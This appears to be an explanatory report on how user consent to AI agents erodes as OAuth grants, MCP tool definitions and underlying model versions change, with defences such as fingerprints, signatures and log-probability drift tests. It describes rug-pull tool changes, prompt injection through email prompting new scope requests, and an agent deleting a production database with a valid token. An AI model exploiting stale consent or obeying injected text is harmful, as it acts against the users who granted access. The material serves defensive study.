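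When the user clicks "Connect", the assistant sends their browser to Google with a list of scopes. The user signs in and approves the list. Google sends the browser back with a temporary code. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token, a string it attaches to each request for mail. Gmail checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the request, without asking the user again.

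Access tokens are short-lived, which limits the damage if somebody steals one. The authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for new access tokens so that the user does not have to return to the consent screen each time an access token expires. This exchange takes place between two servers, without the user, so a single approval can stay in use for months.

### Why refreshing cannot add access

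Parecki (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope*, gives an example with an app that handles payments:

1. The app asks for three scopes, which let it see the user's profile, read payments and make payments. The user approves all three.
2. The authorization server issues an access token that covers only the profile and lasts an hour. It also issues a refresh token that covers all three scopes.
3. Later, the app needs to make a payment. It presents the refresh token and asks for the payment scope, and the server issues an access token for that scope, valid for five minutes. The user sees no dialog.

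If the app now asked for the user's contacts with the same refresh token, the server would return an "invalid_scope" error, because the user never approved access to contacts. The app would have to send the user back to the consent screen.

The limit is what the user approved, not what the last access token covered. In the third step the app gains a power that its first token lacked, but the user had already agreed to it. Hardt and colleagues forbid a refresh request from including "any scope not originally granted by the resource owner". The 2012 standard contains the same rule, as a developer pointed out on the IETF OAuth mailing list, in *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, develops many of the internet's technical standards.)

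Parecki's draft, a personal proposal, would have the server tell the app which scopes its refresh token covers, so that the app can fetch a more powerful token only when it needs one. This is good for security because fewer powerful tokens are in circulation. It helps less with consent, because the user still has to approve payments at the start, perhaps long before the app makes one, and gets no reminder when it does.

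### Asking for each scope when it is needed

The alternative is incremental authorization. *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization* (Denniss, 2020) describes this approach, drawing on Google's own system. An app that works with both calendars and contacts first asks only for what it needs to sign the user in. It asks for calendar access when the user opens the calendar feature. The consent screen typically shows only the new scope, and the authorization server combines it with the earlier scopes in a single grant.

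Before combining grants, the server must verify that the application making the request is the one the user approved before. Denniss therefore treats two kinds of client differently. A confidential client, such as a web service, can prove its identity with a secret kept on its own server. It adds a parameter to its request, and the server includes the scopes the user has already approved in the new grant.

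A public client, such as a phone app, cannot store a secret securely, because anyone with a copy of the app can extract it. Another program could therefore pose as the app, request one harmless scope and receive all the access the user had granted to the real one. To prevent this, a public client requests only the new scope. Once the user agrees, the client presents the refresh token from its earlier grant. The server checks that this token is still valid and belongs to the same client and user, then issues tokens that cover both grants.

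Similarly, Hardt and colleagues want the server to treat a repeated request as though the user had never approved one, unless the client can prove its identity. An agent installed on a laptop may be unable to do so, so its user may have to consent again even when the agent hasn't changed.

Denniss also wrote that if the user refuses, the application should keep the access it already had and should not immediately ask again, because another request might leave the user feeling "badgered". This puts less pressure on users than Chrome's rule for extensions.

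Denniss acknowledges that when the screen shows only the new scope, people may mistake the short list for the complete one. Somebody who lets an assistant post to a website in June may have forgotten that it has been able to read their mail since January, and the risk comes from combining the two permissions. Denniss suggests that the screen could also list the earlier scopes, as long as nobody can impersonate the client.

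The IETF's OAuth working group adopted the draft, but it expired in November 2020 and never became a standard. *Grant Management and Incremental Authorization*, written by a participant in another standards group, describes that group's specification, Grant Management for OAuth 2.0, as a superset of the draft. OAuth 2.1 lets each authorization server decide whether a new grant includes scopes the user approved earlier. The same request can therefore give an application different access on different servers.

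### Users who choose scopes, and administrators who choose for them

For a long time, people had to accept or refuse all the permissions an application requested. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* explains that when an application requests several permissions, or scopes, Google now usually shows a checkbox for each. A user can give a productivity app access to their calendar but not their mail. The app must check which scopes the user granted, turn off features that depend on the others, and ask again only when the user clearly tries to use one of those features. The checkboxes already applied to every project created since 2019, and Google (2025) told developers in February of that year that it was extending them to older projects.

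The checkboxes apply to whole scopes, so a user can't use them to let an application write drafts in Gmail but not send them. They also don't appear when an application asks for a single scope unrelated to signing in, because the user can refuse the request.

Microsoft Entra ID, the sign-in service behind Microsoft 365, lets an administrator consent to an application's permissions on behalf of everyone in an organisation. Employees then see no consent screen for those permissions. Some permissions always need an administrator's approval, and an organisation can stop its employees from consenting to any permissions themselves. If the application later requests a permission that the administrator did not approve, Entra requires consent again. Depending on the permission and the organisation's settings, the employee may be able to give it, or an administrator may have to.

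Google also gives administrators' decisions priority. As of early 2025, its checkboxes did not affect applications that a Workspace administrator had marked as trusted. Administrators can mark Claude as trusted, so employees who connected it to Gmail may have had less choice than people with private accounts. An administrator sees far fewer requests than the employees would in total, and has more reason to read each one. But a single approval then covers every mailbox in the company, including those of the lawyers and the personnel department.

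### How MCP took up incremental consent

MCP bases its authorization rules on OAuth 2.1. They are optional and cover only servers that an agent reaches over the web. A tool server that runs on the user's computer normally takes its credentials from that computer's settings, without a consent screen.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of 25 November introduced what its official changelog calls "incremental scope consent". If an agent with permission only to read files tries to change one, the server refuses the call with an "insufficient_scope" error and names the scope the agent needs. The agent's software sends the user to a consent screen and, if the user agrees, repeats the call with a new token. The software should give up after a few failed attempts.

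Denniss had in mind a user who opens the calendar and is then asked for access to it. With an agent, the model decides which tool to call, so the request may concern a step the user didn't know about. It may also result from a prompt injection in an email. The consent screen names the application and the scope, but it doesn't explain what prompted the request.

The 2025 text let the server choose which scopes to request. It could list only those the call required, add those the user had already granted, or add related scopes "that commonly work together". Under the last option, an attempt to edit one file could trigger a request for permission to delete files too, which defeats much of the purpose of requesting access step by step.

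The next revision, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026), divides the work between server and client differently. The server should name all the scopes for the current operation at once, so that the user does not face several consent screens in a row. The client then adds the scopes it requested earlier. Otherwise, it could replace a token that allows reading files with one that allows only writing, and soon have to ask for read access again. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, presents the change as support for agents whose long-running tasks need more privileges along the way.

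But the new procedure could repeat a request the user has already refused. Clients should include the scopes the user has granted, according to one passage in the official Model Context Protocol text, but should include the scopes the client has *requested* according to its step-by-step instructions. These can differ when the consent screen has checkboxes. If a user refuses access to their contacts, an agent that follows the step-by-step instructions will ask for contacts again as soon as it needs anything else. Developers can avoid this by recording the scopes the server granted, which OAuth requires the server to report whenever they differ from the request.

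According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July revision also requires a client to register again when its authorization server changes, and forbids it from reusing its credentials with the new server. If an authorization response names the server that issued it, the client must check that this is the server it expected.

Both versions tie each token to the address of one MCP server. If the mailbox assistant's tool server got a new address when it moved to another company's machines, the old token would not be valid there, and the assistant would need a new one. If the operator kept the same address, the old token would still work, and nothing would prompt anyone to ask the user.

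### What an application can change while keeping its token

A scope does not cover the purpose of the access, the model that processes the data or the instructions it follows. Hardt and colleagues suggest that an application might register details such as its name, website, description and logo, and their definition of a client "does not imply any particular implementation characteristics". The maker of the mailbox assistant can therefore replace the model, rewrite the system prompt and add a memory without invalidating the assistant's token.

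OAuth works with almost any software because it ignores how the software works. Many web services change their code every day, and if every change ended the grant, their users would have to consent again daily. A conventional program is also limited by its code as well as its scope. A calendar app with permission to delete events deletes one when the user presses the button. An agent with the same permission may delete events whenever its model issues the command, so a new model or instruction can change how the agent uses an unchanged scope.

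WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) describes an agent that calls a tool named "delete_production_database" three hours after the user granted it administrator access. The token is valid and its scope is sufficient, so the call goes through. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, points out that MCP gives the server no standard way to require that a person first confirm they are still there. A server can request a wider scope, but this agent already has the scope it needs.

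Platforms can cover a change of purpose in their policies. A 2022 version of Google's user data policy required developers to notify users and get their consent to an updated privacy policy before using Google data in a new way or for a different purpose. Like the app stores' rules on new uses of data, this requirement relies on developers to follow it, and the token still works if they don't.

### Expiry dates and finer requests

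Letting grants expire is a partial remedy. Hardt and colleagues recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, and they allow servers to revoke them after events such as a password change. An inactivity limit ends access for applications that people have abandoned, much as Android does with unused apps. It does little to limit an agent that checks the mail every morning, because each check can extend the token's life.

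A fixed end date would apply to that agent too. In *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, an IETF OAuth working group draft, Watson (2026) proposes that the server tell the application when its refresh token expires and when the user's authorization expires. The application can then ask for renewal while the user is present, before a task fails halfway through.

Consent may need an end date more for some applications than for others. When its office suite was still called G Suite, Google announced plans to require fresh consent at regular intervals for services that read people's email without their regular direct involvement. Many AI agents fit that description. People who open a mail program every day might notice a change in its behavior, but they may go months without checking an agent that works in the background.

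Expiry limits how long an old approval can cover a changed application, but the expiry date doesn't depend on when the application changes. A developer can replace the model the day after the user consents, and the grant then covers the new model until the grant expires. If nothing has changed by then, the user gets a prompt with no new information, as with Apple's monthly reminder about screen recording.

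The other partial remedy is to make the request more precise. Hardt and colleagues point to an OAuth extension, *Rich Authorization Requests*, that lets an application send a structured description alongside or instead of scopes. An app can ask to pay a certain amount to a certain shop, rather than for permission to make payments in general. A mail service could use the same format to offer access to one folder, or permission to write drafts without sending them, if it defined and enforced those options. An assistant approved only to write drafts would then have to ask again before it could send mail.

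More specific access requests work for limits that the mail service can enforce itself, for example by refusing to send a message or open a folder. A service could also add a field for the model that an assistant uses, but it would have to trust the developer to fill it in accurately, because the model runs on someone else's computers and requests to the mailbox can look the same whichever model produced them.

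## Changes to an agent's tools

An OAuth scope limits what an agent can do in someone's account. Within that limit, what the agent tries to do depends on its tools, which the operator of an MCP server can change at any time. The server publishes a definition of each tool, so the user's software can detect part of a change by comparing the new definition with the old one, but few programs do this.

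### How a client learns about tools

The client is the program that connects an agent to its tool servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification published on 28 July, sets out the exchange between them:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. The server returns a definition of each one. In the specification's example, a tool named "get_weather" has a one-line description and accepts a single input, a city name or zip code.
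3. The client passes the definitions to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs its own code and returns the result.

A tool's definition can also include a display title, icons, the format of its results, and annotations, such as the developer's statement that the tool only reads data. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project that tests ways of detecting changed tools, the developer jkelly-dev1 points out that an approval dialog shows users only the tool's name and description.

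The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it has no rule about what happens to an approval when a tool's definition changes. The list of tools may change over time, and a server can return a different description or an extra input field for a tool of the same name the next time the client requests the list. The list can also differ between users, because a server may show a client only the tools that the client's OAuth scopes permit. So a new tool may appear because the user has granted more access, even if the developer has changed nothing.

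A developer, or somebody who has taken over the developer's server, can use this freedom to turn a harmless tool into a harmful one after people have approved it. Security researchers call this a rug pull.

### When the client finds out

A client discovers a change by requesting the list again and comparing it with the previous one. A server can prompt this by sending a notice that the list has changed, but the notice doesn't describe the change. Under the July revision, the server sends the notice only to clients that have subscribed.

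The server also sets a caching time, which is how long the client may treat the list as fresh. McCaffrey (2026) proposed this in *TTL for List Results* because many clients and servers have trouble keeping open the long-lived connections that change notices require. With a caching time of five minutes, a client that needs the list after two minutes uses its stored copy, but after five minutes it asks the server again. A change notice cancels the stored copy at once. The caching time is only a hint, and a client may ask sooner. The official Python kit for building servers sets it to zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

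McCaffrey considered the security risk minimal because clients can ignore the caching time a server suggests. jkelly-dev1 simulated what happens when they follow it. After gaining the client's trust, a server changed a tool and advertised a caching time of five minutes, while the client made a call every 30 seconds. Nine of twelve calls came before the client noticed the change. When the client refused to cache anything for more than a minute, only one call did. The official software accepts caching times of up to 24 hours. Even a day is short compared with the months an approval can last, and the delay matters only if the client compares old and new tool definitions.

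Most clients apparently don't ask for a new approval when an approved tool begins to accept more inputs. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight clients and security scanners and found none that did, although it could not determine the behaviour of two. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, keeps an approval for as long as the tool's identifier stays the same. The only client it found that checks whether a tool's definition has changed is Vercel's AI development kit, where the check is optional and flags every change.

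### How often servers and tools change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the complete public MCP registry, a directory in which clients look up servers by name. In August 2026 it listed 21,643 servers, and 8,900 of them had published more than one version. Among these 8,900:

- 51.1 percent had changed what they advertise, which means their description, software packages or internet addresses.
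- 40.6 percent had made at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, because every identifier stayed the same while the description or destination changed.
- 4.2 percent, or 370 servers, had moved to a different host under the same name. MCP does not notify installed clients of such a move.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days. Kraishan infers that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. The figure doesn't quite support this, because the time is measured from when the developer publishes the server, and somebody who installs it a month later sees the corrected version. Many of these early changes may be developers tidying up a new listing. But the changes continue, with a median gap of one day between changed versions.

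Most of the changes are probably harmless. Rewording is by far the most common kind. Kraishan counts every reworded description as a silent change, so about nine in ten servers in the silent group had reworded descriptions. Kraishan writes of the moves to another host that "most are surely routine migrations". A search of the source code of 14,353 servers found no openly malicious instructions in tool descriptions, although it would have missed disguised ones. However, servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan attributes both to careless maintenance.

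The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census can't show how often tools changed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions directly across 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. Of the tools in the earliest versions, 32.5 percent had changed by the latest version and another 22.1 percent were gone. Developers of these packages mostly reworded descriptions and added tools, while developers of hosted servers more often adjusted the inputs of existing tools.

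### Fingerprints, and what to put in them

The simplest remedy needs no cooperation from the server's operator:

1. When the user approves a tool, the client computes a fingerprint of its definition and stores it with the grant.
2. Whenever the client fetches the list again, it computes a new fingerprint.
3. If the two match, the tool stays available.
4. If they differ, the client suspends the tool and asks the user to approve the new definition.

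The client's developer must choose which parts of the definition to include in the fingerprint. jkelly-dev1 tested this on eight harmful changes and three harmless ones, such as reordered fields or extra spaces. The last column shows the false alarms that remained when the client put the fields in a standard order and filled in internal references before computing the fingerprint.

| What the fingerprint covers | Harmful changes caught | False alarms | False alarms after tidying |
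|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Name and description | 2 of 8 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Every field in the standard | 6 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Everything the server sent | 7 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Fingerprinting more fields catches more changes but raises more false alarms. Tidying removes most of the false alarms without reducing detection. Also ignoring spacing and unusual characters removed the last false alarm but hid one of the harmful changes. One harmful change was missed by every fingerprint because it occurred in an outside document that the definition referred to. A client can refuse to approve definitions that depend on such documents.

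One developer devised these eleven changes to expose gaps, so they can't show how often a fingerprint would require new approval in practice. Ameur and colleagues estimated this frequency from 604 real releases of 39 servers. A fingerprint covering descriptions and input formats would have required 2,004 new approvals, while one covering only input formats would have required 1,197. Third-party servers caused 1,895 of the 2,004 in 228 updates, or more than eight per update. A client could collect them in one dialog, but a person who has to review eight altered tools after every update will probably stop reviewing them.

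Ameur and colleagues propose asking for consent again only when a tool's new definition accepts something the old one would have refused. Desktop Commander, which runs commands on the user's computer, made such a change in version 0.1.35. It added a field to its "execute_command" tool that lets the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a user who had restricted the permitted commands with one shell in mind could no longer be sure what the restriction covered.

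The proposed rule would have produced 645 consent requests. A compatibility test, which requires consent only when old calls would stop working, would have produced nearly as many, 617, but for different changes. It would have allowed 580 changes without a request, and 412 of those let the agent send something new. The researchers judged that at least 76 of the 412 let the agent influence something important, such as where data goes, and most of the 76 came from two packages. The proposed rule would therefore still produce requests about many fields of little consequence, such as the number of results per page. Somebody could mark those fields as harmless in advance, but a mistake would let a harmful change through.

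In jkelly-dev1's trials, Claude Opus 5 refused all six times to call a tool with a suspicious new input field, while GPT-5.6 Terra called it all six times, though it left the new field empty. Six trials per model are few, but they are enough to show that a client can't count on the model to catch such a change.

### Signed and versioned definitions

A fingerprint reveals that a definition has changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose adding a signature and a version number:

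1. The developer signs each definition with a private key. Any change to the definition requires a new version and a new signature.
2. The client checks the signature against the developer's public key and rejects the tool if it is invalid.
3. The client looks up the version that the user approved. If the server now offers a newer one, the client asks the user to approve it.
4. If the version number is the same but the content has changed, the client logs possible tampering and also asks the user.
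5. After approval, the client stores the new version number, the fingerprint and the permissions.

An outsider who takes over the server must also steal the key to sign a new definition. A dishonest developer already has the key, so only the user can block the change, by refusing it in the third step. That step applies to every new version, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake, so ETDI gives the user no fewer approval requests for such changes than the broadest fingerprint does.

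The signed definition can also contain a fingerprint of the technical contract listing the requests that the service behind the tool accepts. A change to this contract then requires a new version even if the tool's description stays the same, but new code that follows the old contract does not require one. MCP has not adopted the proposal, and its July 2026 specification includes neither a signature nor a version number among the fields of a tool definition.

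### Snapshots held by the platform

OpenAI keeps its own copy of the tool definitions for ChatGPT apps, which it now distributes in packages called plugins. Until recently, any change to a public plugin's tools had to wait for a review. OpenAI's *Submit plugins* still described this rule in August 2026, saying that the developer had to scan the server again, submit a new version and publish it after approval. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why a small change to one tool description had not reached ChatGPT. The reply explained that ChatGPT used the reviewed snapshot and that even this change needed a new version.

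By November OpenAI had replaced this procedure with what it calls continuous review. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, it scans each public plugin's server daily, and automated checks determine which changes go live. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* gives the example of a developer who adds a tool for creating notes, adds a "folder" field to the search tool and deletes the tool for archiving notes. Users are not asked about any of these changes. The archiving tool disappears at the next scan, and the new tool becomes available once it passes the checks. If the checks hold back the change to the search tool, users keep the old definition, and the developer can appeal to OpenAI's human reviewers.

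Company workspaces still use the older approach. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, once an administrator approves a custom server, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of its tools. To update the snapshot, the administrator fetches the current definitions and sees exactly what has changed in existing tools. New actions stay off until the administrator enables them. One person therefore makes the decision with the changes in view. But OpenAI doesn't tell administrators that an app needs review, and users get no explanation when an outdated definition makes a call fail. In *MCP App updates / notification*, the developer Shay-NoodleSeed complained of a similar problem after app updates, when users didn't know they had to reconnect and assumed the app was broken.

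OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes a setting, available for some apps, that lets administrators decide in advance whether to enable all new actions, only those that read data, or none. Separately, ChatGPT may ask users to confirm individual actions. This lets them stop a particular message or deletion, but it doesn't tell them that the tool has changed since they connected it.

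Microsoft is also moving away from human review of each change. Agents in Microsoft 365 Copilot have so far had a fixed list of tools, and any change meant resubmitting the agent, which took days to weeks. Under a new system, which Microsoft is introducing first for its own agents, Copilot fetches the current tool definitions while the agent is in use and compares them with the last known set. Classifiers check each new or altered tool before it goes live. Administrators see a banner saying that an agent's tools can change, but they can stop the updates only by blocking or restricting the agent.

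| Remedy | Who decides on a changed tool | What happens until then |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint in the client | The user | The client suspends the tool |
| ETDI | The user | The client rejects the new definition |
| Public ChatGPT plugins | Automated checks, then OpenAI's reviewers on appeal | The old definition stays in use |
| Custom servers in company ChatGPT workspaces | An administrator | The old snapshot stays in use |
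| Microsoft 365 Copilot, new system | Automated checks | The change does not go live |

Much as Android did, the two platforms have removed the user from the process. Automated checks can examine thousands of rewordings that no person would read, but they have no more information than Google's app reviewers about what a particular employee wants.

### New code behind an old definition

When ChatGPT calls a tool, the call goes to the developer's live server. OpenAI stores the tool's definition but not the server's code, and it warns developers that changes on the server take effect before a scan can discover them. Every remedy that compares definitions has this limit, because the operator of a remote server can replace all its code without changing the definition or its fingerprint.

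An ordinary update can change what a tool does without changing its definition. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives the example of DBHub, a server for working with databases. Version 0.22.2 changed data even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call. The update made the tool safer, but an operator who went back to the older version would undo the improvement, and comparing definitions would not reveal either change.

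If the server runs on the user's own computer, the client can fingerprint the whole software package, as Kraishan recommends. For a remote server, it can only test what the tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) records a tool's answers to fixed test calls and repeats the calls later. In ten rounds of tests on 16 servers, starting 22 days after the first recording, the same seven tools answered differently each time than they had at first, although the recorded version of every server was unchanged. In an experiment with tools that turned harmful, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 percent. Such tests cover only the calls they try. They also work poorly for tools whose answers normally change, such as a weather service, and for tools whose calls have real effects, such as sending emails.

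### Which changes deserve a question

The kinds of change differ in how far they can take a tool beyond what the user approved. No measurements of actual harm are available to rank them, but the following order, from least to most serious, is reasonable:

1. *New wording.* Developers reword descriptions constantly, and asking users each time would produce most of the false alarms. The model reads the description too, however, so new wording can change what the agent does. An automated check and a record that the user can look up are a fair compromise for most tools.
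2. *A new input field.* What matters is what the field controls. A limit on the number of results needs no question. A field that determines where data goes does, and Ameur and colleagues found one in an update to Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages. A new default value can matter as much as a new field. If a call doesn't specify whether a new code repository should be private, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's server makes it public and version 1.4.0 makes it private, according to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*.
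3. *A new action.* A tool that can send mail goes beyond an approval for drafting. It should stay off until somebody enables it, as in ChatGPT's company workspaces. A new way to read data that the agent could already read is less serious.
4. *A new host.* A different company may now receive the data, even if every definition is identical. Kraishan wants the registry to treat a new host as a change that requires re-consent, and OpenAI makes developers submit a new plugin. With only 370 such servers in the registry's first eleven months, asking would cost users little. The client has to record the server's address for this, because the name a server reports for itself proves nothing. In jkelly-dev1's test, a fingerprint tied to that name also approved an identical tool on an impostor's server.
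5. *A new owner.* From then on, every change comes from somebody whom the user never chose to trust. A sale can leave the host, the definitions and even the signing key as they were, much like the browser extension that changed hands for $50, so the client may have nothing to compare. Kraishan notes that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. OpenAI verifies the identity of everyone who publishes a plugin, and a platform that does this is in a better position than the client to notice a new owner and tell the people who approved the old one.

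## Model versions replaced behind the same name

A tool definition describes what a tool can do, but the model decides when to call it and what to put in each field. The model can change while every tool stays the same. In the mailbox example, the AI laboratory starts serving a new version under the model name that the assistant's developer already uses. The mail server receives the same token, the tool fingerprints still match, and the employee gets no notice that a different model now reads her mail and decides what to do about it.

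### Snapshots and aliases

A developer picks a model by writing its name in each request to the laboratory's API. Some names refer to a snapshot, one fixed version, such as OpenAI's "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Others are aliases, which stay the same even if the laboratory replaces the version behind them. An alias saves the developer from editing code whenever a better version comes out, but it lets the laboratory decide when the model changes.

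The model behind a name can change often. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias "chat-latest", which points to the newest model in ChatGPT, got a new version on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, or about every seven weeks. OpenAI recommends other models for finished products. Google has aliases that switch automatically to each new stable version of a model. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a release, according to its *Models overview*.

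Developers cannot always tell from a model's name whether it is a fixed snapshot or an alias that can be moved to a newer version. "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot, while the nearly identical "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that names without a date always lead to the latest version. In Google's list of automatically updated aliases, "gemini-2.5-pro" is both the alias and the version it points to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says snapshots let developers lock in one version, but it lists only one name for the model, with no date.

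### What happens when a version is retired

Using a snapshot postpones a replacement but does not prevent it, because laboratories switch old models off. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the corresponding pages from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which resells other companies' models through its Azure cloud, make different promises:

| | Minimum notice before retirement | What happens at retirement |
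|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | The model stops accepting requests |
| Google Cloud | No minimum given; Google sets the date once the next stable version is out | Requests typically fail |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days; 30 days for previews | The application stops working or moves to a newer model, depending on its settings |

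OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without explaining the difference. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it runs itself, so the same Claude model can have a different retirement date on Amazon's cloud.

Azure offers customers with standard deployments three upgrade settings. Under the first, Microsoft moves an application to each new default version, with at least two weeks' notice. Under the second, Microsoft upgrades the application only when its current version retires. Under the third, the customer refuses automatic upgrades, and the application stops working when the version retires. The first two settings resemble Android's automatic updates, and the third resembles Chrome's rule for extensions.

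On 31 March 2026, Azure retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, a model from a later generation. OpenAI's own API offers one of those two versions until January 2027. Two assistants built on that version could therefore run on different models for more than nine months, depending on whether Azure or OpenAI hosted them.

All these notices go to the companies' direct customers, developers and IT departments. If requests fail because a model has been retired, the developer has to choose a successor, but the employee whose mailbox the AI can access may not notice anything. A snapshot protects the developer from a silent model change, but the developer can still change the model without telling the employee.

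### How much an update can change

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime, the March version of GPT-4 was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

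Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that the test contained only prime numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in how the model guessed looked like a loss of ability. When the researchers later added composite numbers, the drop shrank but did not disappear. GPT-4 fell from 84 to 51 percent, about the score expected from random guessing.

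The distinction between ability and behaviour matters less for consent than it did in that dispute, because someone who lets an agent handle their mail relies on what it usually does. If a new version marks most messages as urgent when the old one marked most as routine, the user has a different assistant, even if both versions can tell urgent messages from routine ones equally well.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou also repeated the same questions to the same version, and its answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in another. Anyone trying to show that a model has changed must first rule out this ordinary variation.

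In the statistical test introduced in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), an auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of a model and from a commercial API that claims to offer it, then checks whether both sets could have come from the same source. The paper reports results for 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company) serving Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude, but they can compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

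### How to detect a replacement

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this very cheaply. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method uses them as follows:

1. Send the same short prompt several times, asking for one token of output and its log probabilities. The researchers used the single letter "x".
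2. Do the same again later.
3. For each token, average the log probabilities in each batch and take the difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences, ignoring plus and minus signs, is the distance between the batches.
4. Mix all the answers together, divide them at random into two groups of the original size, and compute the distance again. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often a random division produces a distance at least as large as the real one. If this is rare, chance is a poor explanation and the model has probably changed.

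Suppose somebody collects four answers on Monday and four on Friday, and the model considers only two tokens:

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's average log probability | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| Friday's average log probability | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The distance is the mean of 0.09 and 0.12, or 0.105, which corresponds to a fall in the probability of "Yes" from about 60 to 55 percent. Eight answers can form two groups of four in 70 ways. If all of Monday's values for "Yes" are higher than all of Friday's, and the reverse holds for "No", only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped produce a distance as large as 0.105. Two in 70 is 2.9 percent, below the usual limit of 5 percent, so the test detects a change. If one of Friday's answers had fallen among Monday's, at least four divisions, or 5.7 percent, would have produced a distance as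 large as the real one, and the test would not have detected a change. With more answers, a single one is less likely to change the result.

In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

### What monitoring has found

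The team checked 189 endpoints from ten companies every hour for more than four months in 2025. They counted a change only if the distance exceeded 1.0, almost ten times the distance in the example, and was far outside the endpoint's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or just under one per endpoint per year. When the researchers asked about some of them, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply.

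None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints changed, and 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected models with downloadable weights. Although the weights are public, a hosting company can compress them to save money, alter the software that runs them or install a different model.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and a second team of colleagues caught one company doing the last of these. They looked for prompts after which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens, so that a tiny change to the model alters which is more likely. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and 8 changed for a sustained period. One was a small Mistral model at Together AI. The company's public changelog confirmed that on 29 January it had redirected requests for this model to a different one, whose name indicates that it is twice the size.

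These methods work less well for the newest closed models. The first needs log probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not provide. The second needs control over temperature, the setting for how randomly the model chooses tokens. GPT-6 Astra does not allow custom values, and Anthropic's API rejects them for Claude 4.7 and later models. Outsiders can still compare complete answers, but this costs more.

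Other studies measure behaviour directly, and their results are more worrying but less certain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. OpenAI can point that name at an updated version, so a replacement is a likely explanation. But none of the behavioural studies the paper reviews states the smallest difference its method can reliably measure.

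### When the weights stay the same

A snapshot fixes the model's weights, but an answer also depends on the software and computers that run them. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but acknowledges that changes to request routing, safety classifiers and the software that selects tokens sometimes produce minor differences. Microsoft goes further and promises that its security patches to the software around a generally available model do not affect outputs.

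In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found them. Chauvin and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own account, report that the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. Some requests had gone to misconfigured servers, so checking the model's name or even its weights would not have revealed the problem.

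In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an error in how the models received images and advised developers who used images to rerun their evaluations. The model names stayed the same. Hardly anyone would want a consent request for this improvement, but a test run on release day no longer described the model.

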